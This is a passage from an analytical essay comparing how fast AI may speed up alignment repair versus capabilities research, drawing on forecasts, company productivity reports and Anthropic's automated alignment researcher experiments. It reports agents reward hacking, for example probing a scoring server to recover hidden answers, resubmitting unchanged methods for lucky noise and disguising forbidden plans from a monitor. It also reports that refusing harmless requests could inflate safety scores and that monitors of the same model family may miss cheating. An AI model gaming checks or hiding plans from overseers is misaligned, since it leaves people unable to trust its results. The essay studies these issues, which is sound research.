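The argument from serial work is weaker as a claim about the ratio of alignment speedup to capabilities speedup. Capabilities research also has steps that nobody can divide, notably large training runs, and an agent that thinks ten times faster doesn't make a training run finish ten times sooner. A long chain of pure thought might therefore speed up more than a long chain of experiments. Serial work would leave alignment behind only if something else were also true, such as alignment having much longer chains, or agents being bad at the patient rebuilding of concepts that the chains require.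 The second seems quite possible, because thousands of copies of one model have all learned from the same literature and may start from the same slightly wrong concepts.

### Which gains arrive first

Even if AI eventually speeds up both kinds of research equally, it may speed up capabilities research first. In the earlier example of a race, people could tolerate a delay of only about 2.7 months before repair caught up.

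Lermen makes this argument in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, a reply to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who hopes for a period in which people can use large amounts of AI labour to align the next generation of models. Lermen thinks this requires more than slow progress, because the AI must also be good at alignment research during that period, ideally before it becomes very good at capabilities research. Lermen finds this unlikely because human researchers haven't followed that order. Many people are good at optimising code, building datasets and designing training environments, and they have made rapid progress, while those working on interpretability, the theory of agents, or stopping prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) have made much less. AI has already helped to design chips, find faster ways to multiply matrices and generate training data, and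 Lermen suggests this happened because such results are easy to specify and check.

The comparison with people is only moderately good evidence, because some of the difference in progress reflects effort. Companies have put far more money and staff into capabilities than into alignment. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from this imbalance, since a neglected field should still have easy results to find.

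Lermen's other reason is that alignment may contain problems that more labour can't solve. He compares it to digging at a site where nobody knows what lies underneath. Enough shovels will clear sand, but no amount of human-level labour will get through bedrock. He expects AI to solve many of the easier problems, such as small ones in interpretability, but to leave the deeper questions about agency untouched.

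*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a different reason to expect capabilities to advance first. It argues that researchers can aim an AI properly only if they understand how it works, and that the same understanding also shows them where the AI reasons badly and how its design limits it. Those faults are probably easier to find than a way to aim the AI, which suggests that capabilities research will make its first large advances before alignment research does. This would be a problem for the symmetry argument even if the two kinds of research share most of their skills, because the shared skills make an alignment researcher's discovery useful to capabilities researchers.

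One reply to Lermen accepted much of his pessimism about theory but expected AI to speed up practical, experimental alignment research. It also argued that if alignment is likely to get its speedup late, people should start automating it as early as they can, especially as companies are already automating capabilities. Lermen agreed that independent groups could do useful work on particular problems with AI assistance. He had aimed the essay mainly at the big companies, where he thinks people use the promise that AI will do the alignment work later as a comforting story while they press on with capabilities.

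### A forecast in numbers

Wehner's forecast in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* quantifies most of these arguments, showing how much each contributes. He asked in what order different areas of research would reach a tenfold speedup. He says his conclusions would be roughly the same for any speedup between twofold and thirtyfold.

His five safety areas are interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, AI control (getting useful work safely out of a model that may be misaligned) and tests for dangerous capabilities. His five capabilities areas are pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, generating training data, agent scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act as an agent) and making models more efficient to train and run.

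For each area, Wehner combined the scores $s_i$ on his seven factors, which run from 1 to 10, into a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 8.6. Safety averages 5.21 and capabilities 6.45, a gap of 1.24. Each factor contributes to the gap the difference between its average scores for capabilities and safety, multiplied by its weight and divided by 8.6.

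| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
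| Limited by labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| All factors | 8.6 | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Feedback and computing power are the largest factors, but they have equal weight and opposite effects, so together they add only 0.13 to the capabilities lead. The rest of the lead comes from smaller factors, mainly insight, scheming and incentives.

The result therefore depends most on how one judges those two factors. If safety research had feedback as good as capabilities research, the gap would shrink to 0.06, effectively a tie. If computing power held back both sides equally, the gap would grow to 2.29. The weights matter too, but only a large change would reverse the order. If the combined weight of the two factors stays at 5, the capabilities lead disappears only when computing power counts about three and a half times as much as feedback. Someone who thinks experiments,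 rather than ideas or labour, set the pace of capabilities research might choose such weights.

One of the smaller factors, the scheming score, reflects the worry that a misaligned model might hold back or sabotage research, which Wehner thinks threatens safety work far more than capabilities work. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether human-level AI will scheme, so a forecast should treat the cases with and without scheming separately. Wehner agreed that a better model would do this, and said he had halved the factor's weight to allow for the doubt. Removing the factor still leaves capabilities ahead by 0.94. Companies could change the incentives score by making different choices, but they could not make alignment theory easier to judge just by deciding to.

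Scores for individual areas range from 4.04 for alignment theory to 7.35 for agent scaffolding. Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93), AI control (5.78) and interpretability (5.53) all score above pre-training algorithms (5.37), which Wehner thinks depend heavily on computing power. The safety work closest to everyday engineering is thus not far behind capabilities work, and alignment theory accounts for much of the low safety average.

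#### How far to trust it

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast. He skimmed a sample of papers and read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area. He then averaged his own scores with those from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, counting his five-thirds as much as theirs combined. For the insight factor, he also had a small Claude model rate ten papers in each area. He says he is unsure of both the scores and the weights, and warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights.

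The scores also measure how open an area is to a speedup, not how large the speedup will be. Scores of 6.45 and 5.21 don't give a value for $r/c$, and Wehner forecasts only the order of the areas. He leaves out how easily the work divides among many workers, which is the entire basis of the serial-time argument; the steps where research has to wait for people; and the chance that some problems get harder over time. If the critics are right about alignment, including these factors would probably widen the gap.

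Another objection would narrow the capabilities lead. The same commenter thought Wehner had misjudged the effect of long tasks, which contribute almost nothing to his result. As agents improve, people have to test them on longer tasks, and an agent that can do a week's work may take a long time to evaluate properly, while many alignment experiments will still take minutes or hours. Capabilities researchers will then need quick substitutes for the slow tests, and only some areas have good ones. Pre-training has perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and efficiency research can hold the model's abilities fixed. If the commenter is right, the capabilities score for feedback is too high, but it would have to fall from 7.5 to about 3.2, slightly below the safety score, to remove the lead entirely.

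Measurements would be better than any of these judgements. Chan and colleagues also suspect that safety is harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour, but they say it is unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams and other teams by different amounts. They recommend that companies measure this, starting with staff surveys and tests of how well AI does each kind of research. Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI would be more reliable but take much more effort.

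Wehner draws on the feedback row of his table to advise safety researchers to turn more of their problems into ones with a measurable score. For instance, they could build model organisms, which are models in which researchers deliberately create a particular fault to test whether a method can find or remove it. This would raise safety's rating on feedback, the factor that contributes most to the gap, but only for faults that people can reproduce on purpose.

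The most serious objection to the forecast came from a reader who pointed out that all five capabilities areas improve the current type of large language model. None resembles the invention of the transformer, the design current language models use, or OpenAI's early experiments showing how much such models gain from size. Finding the next such idea may take a lot of taste and creativity, which would reduce the advantage of capabilities research. In Wehner's model, giving capabilities the same scores as safety for insight and data reduces the gap from 1.24 to 0.78. Closing it would also require worse feedback for capabilities research, which is plausible for an idea too new to have a benchmark. Safety research might also become harder, because methods built for today's models may not work on a new type. Carlsmith, answering a similar point about his own essay, still expects alignment to be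 harder in that case, since some of the difficulty of judging it would probably carry over. Wehner accepted the criticism and said his forecast becomes "significantly less relevant" if advanced AI comes from a different paradigm.

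## How much AI has sped up capabilities research

Estimating the ratio $r/c$ requires a value for $c$, the speedup of capabilities research. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to publish relevant evidence, mostly on how much work agents do and how often it succeeds. Inferring the pace of progress from these figures takes several more steps, and each step makes the estimated speedup smaller or less certain.

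### What the companies report

A study that OpenAI published in November 2026, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

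According to OpenAI's September report, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its staff worked before June. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a lot. Fewer researchers came to the office hours where other teams help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

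People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished successfully. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of it.

The September report gives no separate figures for safety or alignment tasks. The November study groups its results into inputs, process and outputs, with no heading for safety work. OpenAI's figures cover everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so they only roughly approximate $c$.

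*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety and security report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI had automated some components. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

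The 88% is a useful correction to figures about who writes the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share at more than 80% as of May 2026, but a model can write every line of a change and still need a person to tell it what to change or to notice that it has solved the wrong problem.

A month after the Argon report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict it. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

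Both statements could be true, because AI can speed up research even when an index rises at a steady rate. Suppose a lab gains ten points a year on such an index, but easy improvements are running out, so without AI it would have gained only seven points in the latest year. The index shows no acceleration, but the speedup is 10/7, or about 1.4. Someone could also overestimate AI's contribution if the index jumped mainly because the lab bought much more computing power.

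Research could therefore have sped up by a factor of 1.4 while the index stayed steady. A tenfold speedup is much less plausible, because the underlying research would have had to become ten times harder over the same period. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence than a written assessment, and it included no number. The article also attributes a faster launch schedule to self-improvement, but a company can launch models more often by making each upgrade smaller.

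### From finished tasks to faster progress

Suppose a task would take a researcher $h$ hours. Handing it to an agent costs $d$ hours, for writing the instructions and checking the result, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The speedup on tasks of this kind is then

$$s = \frac{h}{d + (1-p)\,h}$$

When a three-hour task takes half an hour to hand over and check, a 23% success rate gives a speedup of about 1.07, a 46% rate gives about 1.4, and 79%, the rate for monitoring training runs, gives about 2.7. If handing over and checking take an hour instead, a 23% rate makes the researcher slower than working by hand, and a 46% rate gives a speedup of only 1.15.

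Researchers also do work that they don't delegate. If the delegated tasks would take half of a researcher's time without AI, speeding them up by a factor of 1.4 speeds up the researcher's work as a whole by a factor of about 1.17. Progress also depends on experiments, and in Cotra's simple model, where computing power counts as much as labour, the speedup of discovery is the square root of this, or about 1.08. With these invented but fairly ordinary numbers, the doubling of the success rate between March and October raised AI's speedup of discovery from about 2% to about 8%.

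That estimate is probably too low. An agent can work while the researcher does something else, a failed attempt often leaves some usable code, and agents run experiments that nobody would have had time for. A much more generous calculation counts each day of agent work as a day of human work. OpenAI's August figure then gives it 4.1 times as much labour as its staff alone, and the square root of 4.1 is about 2. This result is surely too high, because agents spend some of their hours waiting for programs or on attempts that go nowhere, and they do very little of the planning.

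So a speedup of discovery between 1.1 and 2 seems reasonable for OpenAI in the second half of 2026. Even a speedup of 2 would be manageable for the imaginary company that needs six months to repair each new model. Its interval between generations would shrink from twelve months to no less than six, leaving just enough time for repair without help from AI. The published figures therefore don't suggest that automation has already left repair far behind, though a company that was already short of time would be in a worse position. The trend is more concerning, because a success rate that doubles in seven months could soon make these figures outdated.

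The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the 46% as a share of delegated tasks, and people mostly delegate what they think an agent can do. As researchers grow more confident, they may delegate harder tasks, which would lower the rate even as the agents became more useful. They may also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which would raise the rate even if the agents didn't improve.

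For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how tasks had turned out and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. This probably favours work like fixing a program, which either runs afterwards or doesn't, over work like choosing a research direction. If so, the figures leave out much of the research that agents find hardest, which may make up a larger share of alignment research than of capabilities research.

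OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measurements.

### Giving agents the whole question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no automatic score. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central research question of a good paper that isn't public yet and writes its own paper on it. The original authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

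The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, studied the personas a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other, led from the University of Toronto, studied how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted from what the model should expect. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 for model use and five days, which the researchers extended to six. Each also had rented processors, access to the open web and AI tools that would review its drafts.

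The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

The papers were bad, though. The Security Institute's reviewer gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the Toronto reviewer gave the other paper 1, a strong rejection. Both reviewers criticised poorly motivated data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow, and writing so dense that it was hard to see what the agent had found.

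The logs show that both agents went wrong while choosing an approach. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using tests too small to show much either way. It spent its remaining time, about 110 hours, on a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, one of the Toronto authors, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

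The AI reviewers caught many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. This suggests AI may be better at recognising weak research than at improving it. If so, developers could use AI reviews as a training signal. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

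Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped marketable claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent had instructions to double-check and caught it each time.

It is hard to know how far to generalise from two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They repeated the Toronto question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different tools, and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find real data, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing. Both models are several months old, and companies have since released stronger ones. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test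 Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A company's own staff may have better research agents than outsiders can test.

The result's implications for $c$ depend on how closely capabilities research resembles these two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If companies make most of their progress by trying many small changes and keeping those that raise a score, agents could speed up capabilities research a lot without learning to choose a good research direction. Alignment repair might then gain less, because fewer of its problems come with a score. The agent did slightly better on the personas question, which was the closer of the two to alignment, but a difference of one point on a six-point scale is too small to support a comparison.

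### Better measurements

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated research and its effects. Five of them bear most directly on speed:

| Measure | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Which kinds of research agents could do | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
| Trials of people with AI, people alone and AI alone | How much AI adds on the same tasks | Skilled participants are expensive, and results depend on who takes part |
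| Staff surveys | Which teams feel the most benefit | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Time tracking | Whether researchers now direct and check agents more than they do the work themselves | Time spent says little about quality |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast capabilities are improving | Many things besides AI can cause the improvement |

Only the last of these measures progress itself. If reaching a certain benchmark score takes half as much computing power this year as last, efficiency has doubled. A large and lasting rise in that rate would suggest that AI had sped up research, unless bigger training budgets or better data explained it. None of the five measures is enough to determine $c$ on its own, so Chan and colleagues recommend using them together.

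Chan and colleagues also warn that research can speed up beyond people's ability to check it. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and can free researchers from routine work. It could also widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review. Undetected errors look like progress, so a company that reviews less may seem to have a larger speedup than it does. To detect this, they suggest randomly sampling AI-written work and recording how many defects turn up, how serious they are and how long they took to find.

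None of this work measures how much faster AI makes safety researchers. The closest evidence is Leike's informal poll at Anthropic, which implies a labour speedup of 1.1 to 1.3, but it covers only alignment teams and is a year older than OpenAI's latest figures.

Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research is harder to accelerate because safety is hard to measure. The same difficulty makes their suspicion harder to test, since alignment repair has no measure equivalent to the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, which can be used to track capability progress. Current tests of research ability mostly cover software engineering, and Chan and colleagues want more that cover safety work such as interpretability.

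It would be much easier to survey pre-training and safety teams. Every few months, both could be asked the same questions, such as how many hours a week AI saves them on each kind of task. Anthropic has already asked staff whether one of its models could replace a junior researcher. The answers would be subjective, but both groups would probably make similar mistakes, some of which would cancel out in the ratio.

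## What automated researchers have done on failures that can be measured

Two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026 come closer to testing alignment repair than a staff survey of how much faster safety researchers feel, because agents did the research. They worked for days as automated alignment researchers (AARs), proposing methods, running experiments and refining the results with little human direction. Both experiments used outcome-gradable problems, meaning research problems whose solutions a computer can score automatically. The agents did very well, and this is probably the best evidence so far that AI could speed up repair as much as capabilities research. How widely this evidence applies depends on which parts of the work the agents did and which parts people had already done for them.

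### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. Nobody can test training methods for that situation yet, so researchers use a stand-in called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the human's place and trains a stronger one. If the stronger model copies its teacher, it will repeat the teacher's mistakes. A good method would get the stronger model to perform almost as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

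Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to a team of Claude agents. The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and the student had four billion. In the main task, a model picks the better of two chatbot answers to the same request. In two other tasks, it judges whether a solution to a maths problem or a piece of code is correct.

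The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}$$

$P_{\text{teacher}}$ is the weak model's performance, $P_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's performance after the weak model has taught it, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. If accuracy were 60% for the teacher, 70% for the student and 80% for the ceiling, the PGR would be 0.5.

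Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days and reached 0.97. Their 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, storage for code, and a server that scored its predictions. The researchers removed the correct answers from the workspaces and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a score a little under three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow also made the agents worse. Agents with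 no set steps would run a small test of a doubtful assumption before a full training run, but agents told to plan, code and then do a full run skipped that test.

Some of the winning methods were clever. One that reached 0.93 searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to track the truth, and gave more weight to training examples where that pattern agreed with the weak teacher's answers. It then adjusted the model to give the same verdict whichever of the two chatbot answers came first. Wen and colleagues say that agents succeeded with many approaches the team had expected to fail. The team could still follow how the methods worked, in far less time than it would have taken to invent them.

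These results don't show how much calendar time the agents saved, because nobody knows how long the two researchers would have needed to reach 0.97. If they would have got there in another two weeks, the agents were about three times faster, and if it would have taken three months, they were 18 times faster. The agents also used about seven times as much labour, assuming the two researchers each worked eight hours a day for seven days (112 hours in total), and started with the researchers' code for the published methods.

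### How well the methods travelled

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a high score could therefore partly reflect tuning to the test set. To check, they tried two of the agents' methods from the chat task on the maths and coding tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the best human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

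Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models at the time, using its real training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method failed in production, and Anthropic's own summary also calls the tested method the agents' most effective. According to the technical account, however, the tested method estimated how often the weak teacher was wrong and corrected its labels accordingly, and it had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. Nobody reported trying the 0.97 method on a commercial model, so the trial is weaker evidence against the agents' best work than those two reports imply.

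The failure to transfer is still a warning. Wen and colleagues blame the way they measured the big model's opinions. They made it choose between A and B in a single word without reasoning first, which gave signals too weak to correct many labels. They may be right, but they hadn't tried the alternatives. The method that failed on coding had a similar weakness, since it also needed the strong model to have good opinions before training. Anthropic concludes that the agents tend to exploit features of the models and datasets they are given, and that such methods may not work elsewhere. Capabilities researchers run the same risk when they scale up an idea, so failure to transfer doesn't by itself put alignment repair at a disadvantage.

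### The shortcuts they found

The researchers had tried hard to make the tasks resistant to reward hacking, but none of them predicted the hacks that followed. They had, for example, balanced the coding problems so that a model couldn't use difficulty to guess whether a solution was correct.

In maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In coding, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also grouped solutions by the AI model that had written them and worked out which groups tended to be correct. Some trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions and kept whichever happened to score best.

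The most inventive hack used the scoring server to recover the hidden answers. An agent changed its prediction for only one test example and resubmitted. If the score went up, the new prediction was correct. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and used only the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to hack. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. A looser limit made the agents ration their submissions more carefully. Testing on harder problems didn't expose the shortcuts in maths and coding, because the shortcuts worked on those problems too. Moving a method to a completely different task did help, as did having people look at how the methods worked. The agents' five days don't include the time these checks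 take.

### Repairing ten known failures

Weak-to-strong supervision simulates a future problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents working to repair ten failures that models already have: sycophancy, deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, prompt injection, and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). The models under repair were small and open, with two to seven billion parameters.

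For each failure, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods, with enough detail for somebody to reproduce each one. Then five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each repeated the same loop:

1. It read the survey and a leaderboard of everything the team had tried, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method and why it should work, before seeing any results.
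3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data or borrowed good answers from a stronger model, and a further check rejected code that didn't match the paper.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the whole team.

The loop ran for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

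Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares (the $n$th root of their product for $n$ benchmarks), which lowers the score of a method that works unevenly across benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of about 32%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

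Each failure also had a benchmark that was hidden from the agents and drawn from different material. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark tested a model using software tools, while the visible ones used only text. For deception, it put the model under a different kind of pressure to lie. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains carried over. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to another over several turns to draw out bad behaviour. The repaired models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

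According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They closed about 26% of it for sycophancy, the problem GPT-4o had in April 2025.

#### What the capability check allowed

It's easy to make a model safer by making it less capable, so Chen and colleagues tested every repaired model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if its range of plausible scores on any of these tests, allowing for chance, fell entirely below the unrepaired model's.

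This was a fairly loose check. With only 200 or 300 questions in each test, a model could lose around 11 points before it failed. The best method for fixing reward hacking lowered mathematics scores by ten points and still passed. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each fall was small enough to be chance, but if each model had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have fallen only about once in a thousand tries. The ten results aren't fully independent, though, because the same questions tested every model. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged. So the repairs probably reduced capability somewhat, and somebody would have to decide whether the loss was acceptable.

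#### Cheating

After the runs, a monitor read the agents' work, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise in the scoring would raise its score. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. One flagged attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

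The August experiment closed some of the loopholes from April. Agents submitted a trained model instead of individual predictions, so they couldn't recover answers one at a time. But the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and that monitor relied on models of the same family as the agents. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. Anthropic says Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning, so it is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, but it adds that this might not be true of future models.

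### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. Each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a training method, and together submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding graphics processors, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

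The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because they wrote down a method for somebody else to run and never saw a result, so they could not revise it. A fix also scores zero if it misses one benchmark, and on three of the seven failures no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An agent whose fix scored zero would see which benchmark it had missed and try again half an hour later. On the other four failures, where at least one human idea had succeeded, the agents needed 8.6 hours to overtake the humans.

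The results on deception suggest how much iteration matters. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while human ideas closed 20% on average. The agents' best method, according to the summary, did 20% better than the best human proposal. Whether that means 20% or 20 percentage points, the best human idea closed more than 60% of the gap on its only attempt. It was also very similar to the agents' best method. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything it read.

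The agents' score is also the best of about 150, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose 150 methods were equally good, and chance moved each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest would look about 8 points better than it was. The bias is smaller for human ideas, because there were only four or so for each failure and Chen and colleagues averaged each one over three training runs. With the same noise, the best human idea would look only about 2 points too good. This difference in bias is far too small to explain the gap between 85% and 20%, but it could matter where the two sides were close. It affects the comparison with people because that comparison uses the visible benchmarks, but it doesn't affect the evidence that the agents' methods work on the hidden ones, which nobody had tuned anything to.

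Chen and colleagues ran a better test of whether agents need human researchers. They compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were about the same. On jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. The team explored more widely at first, but this difference disappeared after about 20 attempts, and the final scores were no better. In April, by contrast, vague but varied starting points had helped a lot. The August agents may not have needed them because they all began with a broad survey of the literature.

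That survey also shows how much the agents relied on people's work. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed were versions of one published technique, and on power seeking 95% were. As Christiano would expect of a neglected field, the techniques already existed, but nobody had tried 150 variations of each. These results don't show how the agents would do on a failure with no literature. When Chen and colleagues tested the agents on sycophancy without internet access, the score was 29.4% with the survey and 20.7% without it, but they ran each version only once and say that repeated runs vary by more than this.

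### A weaker model repairs a stronger one

In the part of the August work most relevant to the idea that each generation of AI could align its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial training relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The experiment scored all ten failures together, using a Petri audit instead of the public benchmarks. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

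The winning set had about 2,400 examples, made from templates and public datasets. In its summary, Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because normal alignment training has to deal with far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't apply to alignment overall. The agent also chose the winning set by its score on the same audit that produced the 65%, so some of the figure could again be due to luck or a good fit to that audit.

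The experiment models only one short step in the chain of successors. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, so the "weaker" model was almost as capable as the one it repaired. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repair would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that seems to have caused GPT-4o's sycophancy. If later training undoes a repair, somebody has to redo it for every model, and less time is saved than it appears.

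Two longer runs give an idea of where the agents' progress stalls. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another 12 on a 72-billion-parameter model, again on ten failures together. Petri's judge rated bad behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The average fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one, which are real improvements but still far from 1.

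Both runs also stopped improving before the week was over. On the larger model, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and their next 112 attempts were no better. Models could score higher by refusing more. One attempt on the smaller model scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, but it refused too many harmless requests and failed a check designed to catch this. Of the 73 attempts that failed a check on that model, 69 failed this one. In these runs, the agents still had time and ideas to try, but their methods couldn't get past a trade-off between safety and usefulness, so working ten times faster would only have brought them to it sooner.

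### Runs outside Anthropic

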